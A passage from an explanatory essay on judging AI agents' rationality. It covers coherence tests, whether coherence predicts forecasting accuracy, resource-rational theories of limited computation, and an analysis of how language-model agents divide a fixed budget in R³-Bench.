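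Only some of *STEER*'s elements test coherence, including transitivity and independence, although Raman and colleagues use "independence" for a different requirement, that adding an option C should not reverse the agent's preference between A and B. Many of the other questions need a correct answer, and where the axioms did not determine one, the researchers assumed for simplicity that an agent values every dollar equally. An agent that takes $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 therefore loses marks, even though it has not contradicted itself.

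*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines tests from six fields. Some test coherence, such as whether a model judges "A and B" to be more likely than A alone. Others are questionnaires about the model's own habits of thought, or games between several agents built on the same model. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, a model scores as more rational the more often its agents defect, but causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about whether near-identical agents should defect. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models, especially large ones, are highly rational overall, but an average over such different tests is weak evidence about coherence.

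More recent studies test the axioms directly, including *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which covers all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. According to Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* (2026), that study found widespread violations, but models did substantially better when they reasoned for longer.

Coherence tests are especially useful where people disagree about the right answer, as with moral dilemmas. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports five models' choices on 12 sets of dilemmas that varied in severity and order of presentation. A single ranking of moral principles could account for the model's choices in 36 of the 60 combinations of model and set. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of 12 sets.

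A model can also have orderly preferences and still react to irrelevant details. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models rarely chose in cycles, but treats this as separate from whether they ignore irrelevant features of a question. Andrews and Sarkar tested how irrelevant remarks affected forecasts by the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Its incoherence rose significantly when the user mentioned drinking coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70 percent. It rose much more when the user admitted to knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling of 70 percent. Random variation explains little of the model's incoherence, since 95 percent of its answers were identical in all five repetitions.

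But asking for all 14 probabilities in one request removed nearly all of the incoherence. An evaluator who tested the model that way would miss the contradictory answers that users would still get when asking one question at a time.

### Whether coherence predicts accuracy

If coherent forecasters were also accurate, an evaluator could rank forecasts about 2028 without waiting for the outcomes. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this with forecasters built on eight models and questions whose answers were already known. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

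The paper used ten consistency checks. The negation check requires a forecaster's probabilities for an event and its opposite to add up to 100 percent. The conditional check requires the probability of one event, times the probability of a second event given the first, to equal the probability of both. A forecaster failed a check if its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving 50 percent to an event and 60 percent to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on more than half of the questions.

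The table gives correlations with the Brier score. A positive number means that forecasters with fewer or smaller inconsistencies, or fewer exam errors, tended to be more accurate.

| | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on college-level exam questions | 0.55 | 0.38 |

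The combined checks did only slightly better than an ordinary exam, which suggests that much of the correlation comes from some models being more capable overall. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they had few forecasters to compare.

Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship between coherence and accuracy among 15 more recent models. Ranking the models by coherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score, a measure of accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the most incoherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, was about 100 times as incoherent as the most coherent one, GPT-OSS-120B, while the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some of the models may have seen the stock returns in training, which would have improved their accuracy scores.

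To find out whether coherence itself improves forecasts, researchers have to change it and measure the effect on accuracy. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o-mini related questions, adjusted the answers until they were consistent with each other, and returned the adjusted answer to the original question. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved.

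### The argument from closeness to the ideal

Another argument for the standard doesn't rely on correlations. The ideal agent is coherent, and being closer to coherence is better, so the degree of an agent's incoherence measures how bad its decisions are.

Bayesian decision theory defines the ideal agent as coherent, but coherence requires logical omniscience. An agent that sensibly treats a remote digit of π as random is therefore incoherent. Some people also reject particular axioms. Andrews notes that the standard ones rule out a preference for known risks over unknown ones, which may be desirable in an agent facing real uncertainty.

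Coherence can also be intractable to check. If an agent gives a probability of 1 to every clause in a 3-SAT problem, its beliefs are coherent only if some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all the clauses, so the evaluator would have to solve the problem to check the agent's coherence. Even in the stock test, the number of possible outcomes grows quickly. Andrews and Sarkar divide each day's return into four ranges, which gives 256 possible outcomes for four days and about a trillion for 20.

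The claim that closer to the ideal is better conflicts with the economic theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. If one condition of the ideal cannot be met, meeting more of the others can make things worse. Suppose the shop's ideal order is a freezer and a load of ice cream. If no freezer is available, ordering only the ice cream is closer to the ideal than ordering nothing, but it is a worse decision. Wiens (2019) argues that the problem also arises outside economics, and that the second-best option needn't even look like the best feasible approximation of the ideal.

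The car buyer shows how this can happen with coherence. A buyer who always took the cheapest car would never choose in a cycle, but would choose a one-star car over a four-star car to save a dollar. Ignoring small price differences usually leads to better choices, but it also makes the cycle possible. One could object that a third rule, such as counting each star as worth $500, beats both. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* includes the reply that considering all available information is often too much work for a limited agent. This reply is more convincing for a person comparing hundreds of cars than for a language model comparing three.

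The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that closer to the ideal may always be better if we describe the options only by features that are valuable in themselves, and if more of each feature is always an improvement. In the freezer example, that would mean comparing profits instead of items ordered. This would support using coherence as a score only if coherence were valuable in itself, but a shop owner presumably wants it for the sake of the profits.

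A better defence exists for beliefs, because Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel proved in 2017 that moving incoherent probabilities straight towards the nearest coherent ones makes them more accurate whatever happens. In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek credits Staffel with showing that some such move also reduces the losses a Dutch book could inflict.

The forecaster who gave 60 percent to both rain and no rain has a total squared error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether it rains or not. The nearest coherent forecast, 50 percent for each, has a total of 0.50, so switching to it always reduces the error by 0.02. Switching to a different coherent forecast may not reduce the error. For example, a forecast of 90 percent for rain and 10 percent for no rain is coherent, but its total error is 0.02 if it rains and 1.62 if it doesn't, so on a dry day it is far less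 accurate than the incoherent forecast.

The theorem therefore supports a particular way of correcting one agent's beliefs, but not ranking different agents by their incoherence. It also guarantees an improvement only in the total. If it rains, lowering the forecast for rain from 60 to 50 percent makes that forecast worse, and only the forecast for no rain improves. This may partly explain why Paleka and colleagues' adjusted forecaster, which returned only one of the answers, was not reliably more accurate.

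An agent can be perfectly coherent and still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent. In the shop, an agent that is certain supplier B never delivers will always order from A and earn $40. Another agent gives B a 90 percent chance of delivering and a 15 percent chance of not delivering. These chances are incoherent because they add up to more than 100 percent, but the agent still values B at 0.9 × 60 − 0.15 × 50 = 46.5, orders from B, and earns $49 on average.

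An evaluator can infer a minimum amount of error from an agent's incoherence. The true probabilities, if there are any, must be coherent, so an agent's largest error is at least as big as its distance from the nearest coherent forecast. For Mistral Small 3.2 that distance averaged 0.199, so on a typical stock and day at least one of its 14 probabilities was off by about 20 percentage points or more. A distance near zero gives no information about the size of a model's errors.

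### Whether incoherence costs anything

Even a real contradiction may do no harm. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig argue that there is little evidence that incoherence causes people losses, or that people fail to learn from such losses when they occur. They looked at more than 100 studies of intransitive choice and found no case of a person being repeatedly exploited as a money pump. Researchers had seldom looked for such losses, so the losses may still occur, but the finding puts the burden of proof on anyone who treats incoherence as a serious fault.

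People have defences that make money pumps hard to operate. The car buyer would probably become suspicious by the third fee, and would remember the dealer the next day. An agent that foresaw all three offers could refuse the first. *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore considers agents that know from the start which offers are coming and still pay for what they could have had for nothing.

A language-model agent may lack some of these defences. An agent that starts each session without memory of the last can accept the same three offers every time. A company may run thousands of copies with the same weakness, and an adversary can try different wordings with little effort until one works. A loss of $30 per round becomes $30,000 after a thousand rounds. According to Andrews, researchers have already constructed Dutch books and money pumps from language models' answers.

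An evaluator who can construct a Dutch book against an agent may not be able to make money from it. Andrews and Sarkar point out that nobody can trade on the forecasts they studied, so the "profits" they report only measure incoherence. A model that gives a probability when asked has not agreed to bet on it. A simple rule, such as never paying to return to an earlier order, would also stop the car dealer without making the agent's preferences coherent. An evaluator worried about exploitation can test for it directly by letting an adversary trade with the agent and counting how much the agent loses.

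## Resource rationality: the best use of limited computation

Coherence tests ignore how long an agent takes to decide. Suppose the shop's agent spends three days comparing suppliers and finds the best one, but learns that its offer expired on the second day. The agent's beliefs and preferences may have been coherent throughout, but an agent that ordered from a decent supplier within a minute would have served the shop better.

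Resource rationality weighs the quality of a decision against the computation used to reach it. The agent that treats a remote digit of π as a coin toss can meet this standard, because working out the digit would take far more computation than the possible winnings could justify.

### From "good enough" to the best program

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that a theory of rational choice has to allow for people's limited time and ability to deliberate. He described a rule called satisficing, in which a person decides what would be good enough, looks at the options one by one, and takes the first that qualifies. Russell and Subramanian note in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that this work described many real decision makers well but did not lead to a general account of what a limited agent should do. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed such an account, which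 he called type II rationality: maximising expected utility while counting the time and effort of deliberation as a loss.

Horvitz, in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), applied this idea to medical software. He separated the value of a computation's result from the drawbacks of obtaining it, such as delay. In his main example, a program in an intensive-care unit must decide whether a patient with breathing trouble needs an expensive treatment. The longer the program computes, the more precisely it can estimate the probability that the patient has the condition the treatment is for, but the patient is gasping for breath while it runs. A physician has specified in advance how quickly an answer loses value.

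The program can use a slow simulation, which is more precise in the end, or a simplified model, which is more precise early on. Horvitz drew curves for the two methods. Here is a version with invented numbers:

| | Value of the answer if immediate | Value if it loses 5% a minute | Value if it loses 30% a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 1 minute | 60 | 57.0 | 42.0 |
| Simulation, 4 minutes | 90 | 73.3 | 21.6 |
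| Simplified model, 1 minute | 70 | 66.5 | 49.0 |
| Simplified model, 4 minutes | 75 | 61.1 | 18.0 |

For a stable patient, the program should run the simulation for four minutes. If the patient's oxygen level suddenly drops, it should switch to the simplified model and answer after one minute.

But choosing between methods takes time too, and so does deciding how long to spend on that choice. Horvitz noted that someone has to stop this regress by limiting the effort. Russell and Subramanian add that working out the best way to deliberate about a decision is often harder than making the decision, so an agent that tried to be rational in Good's sense could end up worse off.

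Their solution was to look for the best program instead of the best deliberation for each decision. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine M in an environment E if it is

l* = the program l in L(M) with the highest V(l, M, E)

Here L(M) is the set of all programs that M can run, and V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of what happens when M runs l in E. V already includes the consequences of any delay, including time the program spends choosing how to compute. A program that always stops after three steps is optimal if no other program in L(M) has a higher expected utility.

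Some program can always meet this standard, even when none can meet the ideal. Russell and Subramanian give the example of tournament chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory. A program that searched for the perfect move would lose on time. But 8 megabytes is about 67 million bits, so the machine can hold only about 2^67,000,000 programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected results.

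Nobody knows which program is the bounded-optimal one, so an evaluator usually can't measure how far an agent falls short of it. But sometimes the evaluator can find a better program for the same machine, which proves that the agent falls short. If a new prompt lets the same language model earn more for the shop at no extra cost, the old agent was not bounded-optimal. Proving that an agent is bounded-optimal is as hard as proving that a delivery route is the shortest, because both require ruling out every alternative.

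Russell and Subramanian produced such proofs for very simple machines that choose from a list of ready-made rules. Suppose there are three rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is known to be 8 seconds, the best program runs the 7-second rule. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds, that rule has a 30 percent chance of finishing and is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average. The 5-second rule has a 50 percent chance of finishing and is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average, and no combination of the three does better.

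In other cases, an agent does better by running several rules in turn, so that it always has an answer ready. In a simulated mail-sorting machine, the best sequence of rules outperformed the best single rule by about 7 percent on the same hardware when roughly six letters arrived per minute.

### Allowing for a faster machine

Exact bounded optimality is so strict that it is hard to prove anything general about it. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define asymptotic bounded optimality, which ignores constant factors in speed, as complexity theory does. A program l has this property if there are two fixed numbers, k and n₀, such that for every rival program l′ and every level of complexity n above n₀,

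V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

V* is a program's worst result in any environment of complexity n, and kM is a version of machine M that is k times as fast. So the program may lose to its rivals on equal hardware, as long as a computer k times as fast would let it match any of them on all sufficiently complex problems. The definition speeds up the machine instead of giving the program more time because these programs decide for themselves how long to run. (There is also an average-case version, which uses expected results.)

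With this allowance, a single program can handle any kind of time pressure. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and so on. With the three rules above, it runs nothing for the 1-second deadline, the 2-second rule once each for the 2-second and 4-second deadlines, and the 7-second rule for the 8-second deadline. On a machine four times as fast, it has an answer worth 0.2 after half a second and one worth 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, no program has any answer before 2 seconds, or one worth 0.7 before 7 seconds.

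This helps a designer who doesn't yet know the deadlines. It is less useful for ranking agents, because an agent can still count as optimal when it needs four times as much computing power as its best rival, and its owner has to pay for the extra computing power.

### A price on thinking

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply bounded optimality to the human mind. Their formula for the best way to make a particular decision is

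h* = the heuristic h in H with the highest E[utility of the result] − E[cost of the computation]

H is the set of heuristics, or decision rules, that a given brain can carry out. The cost depends on how much time, memory and attention the rule uses, and what else the person could have done with them. If the person doesn't know the exact environment, the formula averages over all the environments that fit what the person has learned. The formula for Russell and Subramanian's simple machines has the same form. If the penalty per second is c, the best rule is the one with the highest quality minus c times its running time.

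People don't have to solve this formula in their heads. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution and learning have already found good rules for most decisions, so people only have to apply them. Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, similarly treat the optimisation as the researcher's tool. The researcher needs to specify a machine, a utility function and the environment to which the agent has adapted, which may differ from the test environment.

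The procedure has five steps. For a shopper choosing a phone, it might go like this:

1. Describe the problem. The shopper wants the most useful phone for the money.
2. Assume which mental operations are available, such as reading a review or comparing two prices, what each of them costs, and how much a better choice is worth.
3. Work out the strategy with the best trade-off. This might be to read reviews until one phone scores at least four stars.
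4. Compare the strategy with what shoppers actually do.
5. If they differ, revise the description of the problem or the assumed limits, and repeat. Stop when the predictions are accurate enough or the assumptions are sufficiently realistic.

### When to stop thinking

The same trade-off applies to each further step of thought. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus the value of the resources it uses. Suppose an agent has a task worth 10, and each step of thought uses resources worth 0.5. Without thinking, the agent succeeds with probability 0.70. One step raises this to 0.78, which is worth 0.8, or 0.3 more than the resources used, so the agent should take it. A second step raises the probability only to 0.81, which is worth 0.3, or 0.2 less than the resources used, so the agent should stop after one.

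An agent that looks only one step ahead can go wrong on other tasks. For example, an agent repairing a program could write a test for its repair. Writing the test doesn't improve the repair by itself, but running it and fixing what it reveals raises the probability of success from 0.70 to 0.90.

| Steps taken | First task: success | First task: value after costs | Repair task: success | Repair task: value after costs |
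|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 7.0 | 0.70 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 7.3 | 0.70 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 7.1 | 0.90 | 8.0 |

The one-step rule stops immediately on the repair task because writing the test, by itself, subtracts 0.5 from the net gain and adds nothing. The rule therefore misses a net gain of 1.0.

Looking further ahead would fix this, but the number of possible sequences of thoughts grows quickly. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (Krueger, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) treats choosing what to think about next as a separate decision problem, which computer scientists call metareasoning. The states are the agent's current beliefs. At each step, the agent either performs a computation, which carries a penalty, or stops thinking and acts. Solving this problem exactly is usually too hard, so the paper's algorithm estimates the value of information as lying between the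 value of one more piece of information and the value of knowing everything.

On the repair task, one more step is worth 0 before costs, and knowing everything would be worth 3.0 if it guaranteed success. Giving the higher figure 30 percent of the weight produces an estimate of 0.9, above the cost of 0.5, so the agent correctly writes the test. But the same weights would make it take the wasteful second step on the first task, where the estimate is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 2.2 = 0.87. Good weights depend on the kind of task, and an agent has to learn them from experience.

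An evaluator should therefore expect even a resource-rational agent to stop too early on some tasks and think too long on others. Lieder and Griffiths make this point about people. They argue that controlling one's own thinking optimally would be even less tractable than making optimal decisions, so the fair test of a way of thinking is how well it does on average across the situations to which it is adapted. A single case of overthinking, even an obvious one, is weak evidence that an agent uses its computation badly overall.

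### An experiment with 2,368 people

Krueger and colleagues tested how closely people's strategies match the resource-rational ones. In each round, participants chose one of six gambles, each with four possible outcomes. They could see the probability of each outcome, but the 24 payoffs were hidden. They could reveal a payoff by clicking on it, usually for a fee. The 50 versions of the game varied in the fee, the stakes and how unequal the outcomes' probabilities were. About 47 people played each version, for 20 rounds each.

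The researchers used their algorithm to find a near-optimal way of clicking for each version and sorted the results into types. One type was take-the-best, a heuristic psychologists already knew, which involves looking only at the payoffs for the most likely outcome and choosing the gamble with the highest one. Another was to look at nearly everything and calculate each gamble's expected value, which made sense mainly when clicks were free.

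The other two types were new. In one, the player looks at payoffs for the most likely outcome and stops as soon as one is high enough, which combines take-the-best with Simon's satisficing. In the other, the player also checks the second most likely outcome for the most promising gambles.

People used all four strategies and adapted them to the game much as the model did. They looked at fewer payoffs when clicks were more expensive, and they used take-the-best more often when one outcome was much more likely than the rest. But they sometimes chose at random without looking at any payoffs, which the model never did. On average they made 3.8 fewer clicks than the model and earned 57.1 percent as many points.

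Krueger and colleagues attribute 63 percent of this gap to people choosing the wrong strategy, and more than half of that to gambling at random. Smaller parts came from carrying out a strategy badly and from misusing the information they had revealed. The remaining 23 percent might not be a mistake, because moving the mouse and thinking about numbers take effort. When the researchers added a penalty for this effort to each click in the model, large enough to make it click as rarely as people did, the model also earned less. But they caution that people may instead be gathering too little information. The abstract of their 2022 draft said that people tend to do so, but the abstract of the published version, *Identifying Resource-Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2024), does not.

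The experiment is good evidence that people's shortcuts are sensible responses to costs, because the researchers set the fees and people changed their strategies when the fees changed. It also shows that people fall well short of the standard if the fee is counted as the only cost. The size of the shortfall depends partly on how much hidden effort one assumes.

### Whether the right costs can excuse anything

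If a researcher can add hidden penalties for computation until the behaviour looks optimal, any behaviour can meet the standard. In the first of the two tasks above, the first step of thought is worth 0.8 and the second is worth 0.3. Taking no steps is therefore optimal if the penalty per step is above 0.8, taking one is optimal if it is between 0.3 and 0.8, and taking two is optimal if it is below 0.3.

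*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Lieder and Griffiths's paper with replies from other researchers, several of whom raised this problem. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus wrote that, taken to its limit, the claim becomes meaningless, because everything a brain does is consistent with the way it is built. They also gave examples that are hard to explain by a shortage of resources, such as parachutists forgetting to pull their ripcords and people dying while taking selfies. Ordinary people can greatly improve their memory with simple tricks, so its usual limits can't be a fixed property of the brain.

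Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs complained that researchers have no rule for what counts as a limit. Researchers use time to explain decisions, memory capacity to explain forgetting, and effort to explain how people talk. Bates and his co-authors would allow only one kind of limit, the amount of information a system can carry. Cvetomir Dimov pointed out that the resources each mental process uses are hard to measure because every experiment involves several processes at once. He recommended taking these measurements from a single model of the whole mind.

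In their response, Lieder and Griffiths say that researchers must either base the assumed limits on independent measurements or test them afterwards. They reject using a single kind of limit because a shortage of time differs from a shortage of memory, and because information capacity doesn't measure how much computing a mind can do with the information it has. They suggest that human memory may have adapted to navigation and social life in the distant past, which would explain why it is bad at remembering ten-digit numbers. But this gives the researcher one more thing to adjust, since an agent that isn't optimal for its present environment can look optimal for some past one.

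Independent measurement would answer the objection, and keeping the penalty for computation fixed across tasks would partly answer it. No single penalty can justify an agent that takes no steps on one task and two on another when the steps use the same resources and bring the same benefits on both. Lieder and Griffiths accept a similar test: when researchers have to estimate a limit from behaviour, they should judge the model by how well it predicts behaviour it was not designed to explain.

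Lieder and Griffiths also concede that mental limits are still difficult to measure, and that poor performance can result from a bad strategy, a real limit, or both. They propose to separate these causes by assuming that the strategy is optimal and working out what the limits must be. An evaluator who did this would be assuming what the evaluation is supposed to test, though it may be a good way to discover how a mind works. Lieder and Griffiths say that their method is not meant to prove that people are rational, and that its results can serve as a standard only once researchers have established the limits empirically.

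Another commentator, the philosopher Matteo Colombo, asked why anyone ought to meet this standard. The reply was that its authority comes from expected utility theory, because a resource-rational mind gets as much utility as it can within its limits. The standard therefore shares some of that theory's problems. Averaging over possible environments requires listing them, and Lieder and Griffiths acknowledged that researchers had so far applied the method only to simple laboratory tasks with a fully known structure.

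### What an AI agent's thinking costs

The resources an AI agent uses to think are much easier to measure than a person's mental effort. An evaluator can record how long the agent ran, how many tokens it used (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, for which providers charge) and how much the owner paid. The evaluator also doesn't need to allow for fatigue when an agent stops early.

The log still omits some things that should count against the agent. Horvitz counted it against a program if a physician couldn't understand its recommendation. Similarly, the shop's owner may spend an hour checking an order that took the agent ten cents' worth of tokens to write.

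The evaluator also has to decide what counts as the machine. If it is a particular language model, the possible programs are the prompts and scaffolds one could use with it, and the agent does badly if another prompt would have worked better. If the machine is the chips, the model's billions of weights are part of the program, and the agent may do badly because its developers could have trained a better model for the same chips. If the machine includes the model, the prompt and the scaffold, only one program is possible, so every agent is bounded-optimal. This is the empty version of the standard that Davis and Marcus warned about, and measuring tokens doesn't rule it out. The sensible choice depends on what the person using the score can change. A shop owner, for example, can usually change the prompt or switch to another agent, but can't retrain the model.

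Someone also has to put a dollar value on time. Suppose agent X takes one minute to choose a supplier and earns the shop an average of $44 per order, while agent Y takes 30 minutes and earns $49, both after paying for tokens. If a minute of delay costs the shop 10 cents, Y is better, netting $46.00 per order against $43.90 for X. If it costs 20 cents, X is better, netting $43.80 against $43.00. The ranking changes at about 17 cents a minute, or roughly $10 an hour.

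An evaluator cannot find out what that price should be by measuring the agents. In Horvitz's hospital, a physician supplied it, and Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent, part of the problem its designer has to solve. For the shop, the natural person to ask is the owner, whose price may be close to zero overnight and very high just before a supplier's deadline. An evaluator testing agents for many users has no single right price, but can report that Y is better below $10 an hour and X is better above it.

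The price of tokens also affects whether an agent is judged to be overthinking. At 0.5 per step, the second step in the first task was a waste because it gained only 0.3. If the provider halves its prices, the step costs 0.25 and is worth taking, so the same agent may now be thinking the right amount.

The agent also needs to know these trade-offs. When every second of delay makes a result less valuable, even Russell and Subramanian's all-purpose program can't determine when to stop unless someone gives it information about that loss. If the owner never told agent Y that delays were a problem, its slow answers may be due more to poor instructions than to poor judgement.

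## How well language-model agents spend a limited budget

An evaluator who can't say how much an agent's time or tokens are worth can set a fixed budget and count the jobs the agent completes. A low count may mean that the agent lacks the skill for the jobs, or that it has the skill but spends the budget on the wrong ones. Only the second is bad allocation, and an ordinary test score doesn't separate the two.

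### Six problems under one budget

In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to separate how well a model spends its budget from how well it solves problems. They give each model six problems under a single budget, then compare the number it solves with an estimate of how many it could have solved with that budget, based on its results on the same problems one at a time.

There are 50 of these six-problem contests in each of three subjects: olympiad mathematics, competitive programming and abstract puzzles. Every contest has three easy problems, two medium ones and one hard one, in random order and without labels. In the tool-free setting, the model can only write, and the budget is a number of tokens. In the agentic setting, it works at a computer terminal, and the budget is a number of actions, such as running a program. Thinking between actions does not count toward the budget.

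Some models write far more than others, so the researchers first measured how much each model used on a contest without a limit. They then set each model's budget at 20 or 80 percent of that amount.

Next they ran the model on each problem separately, five times at each of five budget levels: 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent of its natural use on a whole contest. The success rates at these levels form the problem's response curve. Here is an invented example with three problems:

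| | Success rate at 5% | Success rate at 10% | Success rate at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Problem B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Problem C | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

With a total budget of 20 percent, the best plan is to spend 10 on A, 10 on B and nothing on C, for an expected 1.8 correct answers. Computer scientists call this a knapsack problem, because it resembles packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. With six problems and six options for each (the five levels and zero), a program can simply check all 46,656 plans. The best plan's expected score is the standard. It is an oracle, because it uses response curves that the model never saw. The gap ratio is the share of the oracle's score that the model failed to achieve:

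gap ratio = (oracle score − contest score) / oracle score

These are the results for two models in tool-free mathematics:

| | Budget for six problems | Problems solved | Oracle | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, 20% | 229 tokens | 0.72 | 1.28 | 43.75% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, 20% | 8,317 tokens | 3.54 | 3.70 | 4.32% |
| GPT-5.5, 80% | 913 tokens | 2.52 | 2.80 | 10.00% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, 80% | 33,265 tokens | 4.32 | 5.06 | 14.62% |

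In the first row, GPT-5.5 fell short by 0.56 problems out of 1.28 (43.75 percent), and Qwen by 0.16 out of 3.70, but at the larger budget GPT-5.5 has the smaller gap. The two models' budgets are also very unequal, partly because the researchers ran GPT-5.5 with its thinking mode off. GPT-5.5 had about 38 tokens per problem, barely enough for a sentence or two, so the 43.75 percent is weak evidence of how it would divide a budget large enough to reason with.

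### What went wrong in the contests

The main results cover six models, two settings, two budgets and three subjects, or 72 combinations. The oracle scored higher than the model in 71 of them. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8 in agentic mathematics with the 20 percent budget, where both scored 4.46. That budget allowed only one action, so there was little to misallocate.

Ten people read the runs and labelled the main cause of each miss, meaning a problem that the oracle would have spent budget on but the model didn't solve. In the agentic setting at 20 percent, four of the six models missed problems most often because they had spent the budget on other problems. At 80 percent, four models missed problems most often because they stopped after partial progress. Only one person labelled each run, so how often two readers would have agreed is unknown.

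In one programming contest, DeepSeek-Chat used all ten of its actions on one problem. It wrote and rewrote a program, repaired it until it compiled, and ran one test. The answer was wrong, and it never attempted the other five problems. In separate runs, it had solved four of those five with two actions each.

In the tool-free setting with the 20 percent budget, every model also used more than an equal share of its output on the first problem. The share ranged from 20.5 to 52.9 percent, when an equal share would have been 16.7 percent. All six models were less accurate on the last problem than on the first at both budgets. Working in order is as good as any other order if the budget covers only two or three problems and the agent can't tell which are easy, but it is a mistake if a quick look would have shown that the fifth problem was easier than the first.

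Wang and colleagues also estimated what each model would have scored by splitting its budget into six equal shares. According to the abstract, the equal split beat three of the six models in the tool-free setting at 80 percent, but a later passage lists four: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8. The appendix doesn't include the equal-split scores needed to check which count is right. The estimate is also generous, because it counts a problem as solved if even one of 25 runs succeeded within a sixth of the budget. If each run had a 10 percent chance of succeeding, the problem would have a 93 percent chance of being counted as solved, although an agent that tried it once would usually fail.

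The researchers conclude that general capability does not predict the gap, but they compared only five models, too few to rule out a strong relationship. They correlated gap ratios with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one scale. The average correlation was −0.29, a weak tendency for more capable models to have smaller gaps. In agentic programming the correlations were −0.8 and −0.9, but with so few models even these were not statistically significant.

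Better evidence comes from an experiment that kept the models and budgets the same and restricted how they could spend. Under rule A, a model had to spend one action on every problem before spending a second on any. Rule B added that, once the model had done this, it could check an unchanged answer only once more. The researchers tried both rules on three models in the agentic setting at 20 percent. These are the programming scores:

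| | Model's own choices | Rule A | Rule B | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.60 | 4.10 | 3.86 | 4.90 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.02 | 2.92 | 2.66 | 3.90 |
| Hy-3 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.36 | 3.00 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 1.5 more problems under rule A with the same skills and the same seven actions, so its own allocation had been poor.

Across all three subjects, at least one rule beat the model's own choices in six of nine cases. The results for mathematics and puzzles are hard to interpret because the budgets were only two or three actions, so no model could reach all six problems and rule B's extra restriction could never take effect. Yet scores under the two rules differed by up to 0.40 problems, which must be due to chance or to the wording of the instructions. Most of the gains and losses in those subjects were no larger than 0.40 problems.

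### What the oracle measures

The oracle knows which problems the model can solve and how many actions each one takes. Suppose three of the six problems take one action each, the model cannot solve the other three, and the budget is three actions. If an agent cannot tell which are which, it can solve at most 1.5 on average, while the oracle solves 3. Even an agent that makes no mistakes then has a gap ratio of 50 percent. The oracle standard has the same fault as judging an agent by whether it knew a remote digit of π, but the fault is smaller because an agent can often see that a problem looks hard.

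Luck also inflates the oracle's score. Suppose the budget covers only one of six problems, and the model solves each of them half the time. Every choice then has an expected score of 0.5. But the oracle picks the problem with the highest success rate in five runs, and the highest of six such rates averages about 0.77. The gap ratio would be about 35 percent even though no other choice would do better. The researchers could avoid this by using some of the runs to choose the plan and the others to score it. They acknowledge the sampling error, and add that the oracle may also miss good plans that fall between its five levels.

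The published scores don't quite fit the published method either. The smallest level is 5 percent, so a budget of 20 percent covers at most four problems, and the oracle should never score above 4. But the oracle's average for Claude Opus 4.8 in tool-free mathematics is 4.30. Perhaps the calculation counted only the tokens a successful run used, which can be fewer than the level allows.

Distraction by the other problems is a less serious concern. When Wang and colleagues showed two of the models all six problems but asked for only one answer, with a generous budget, accuracy fell by an average of 1.1 percentage points.

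The gap ratio compares each model with itself, so an owner can't use it to choose between models. A weak model that can solve only one easy problem, and always does, has a gap ratio of zero. (If it can solve nothing, the ratio is undefined.) In agentic programming at 20 percent, GPT-5.5 solved 1.92 problems against an oracle score of 2.00, a gap of 4 percent, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 2.60 against 4.90, a gap of 47 percent. DeepSeek solved more problems despite its larger gap, but it also had seven actions to GPT-5.5's two.

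It also leaves out part of resource rationality. The resource-rational formula penalizes every computation, but here tokens carry no penalty until the budget runs out, so a model gets no credit for finishing early.

### Testing allocation without the skill

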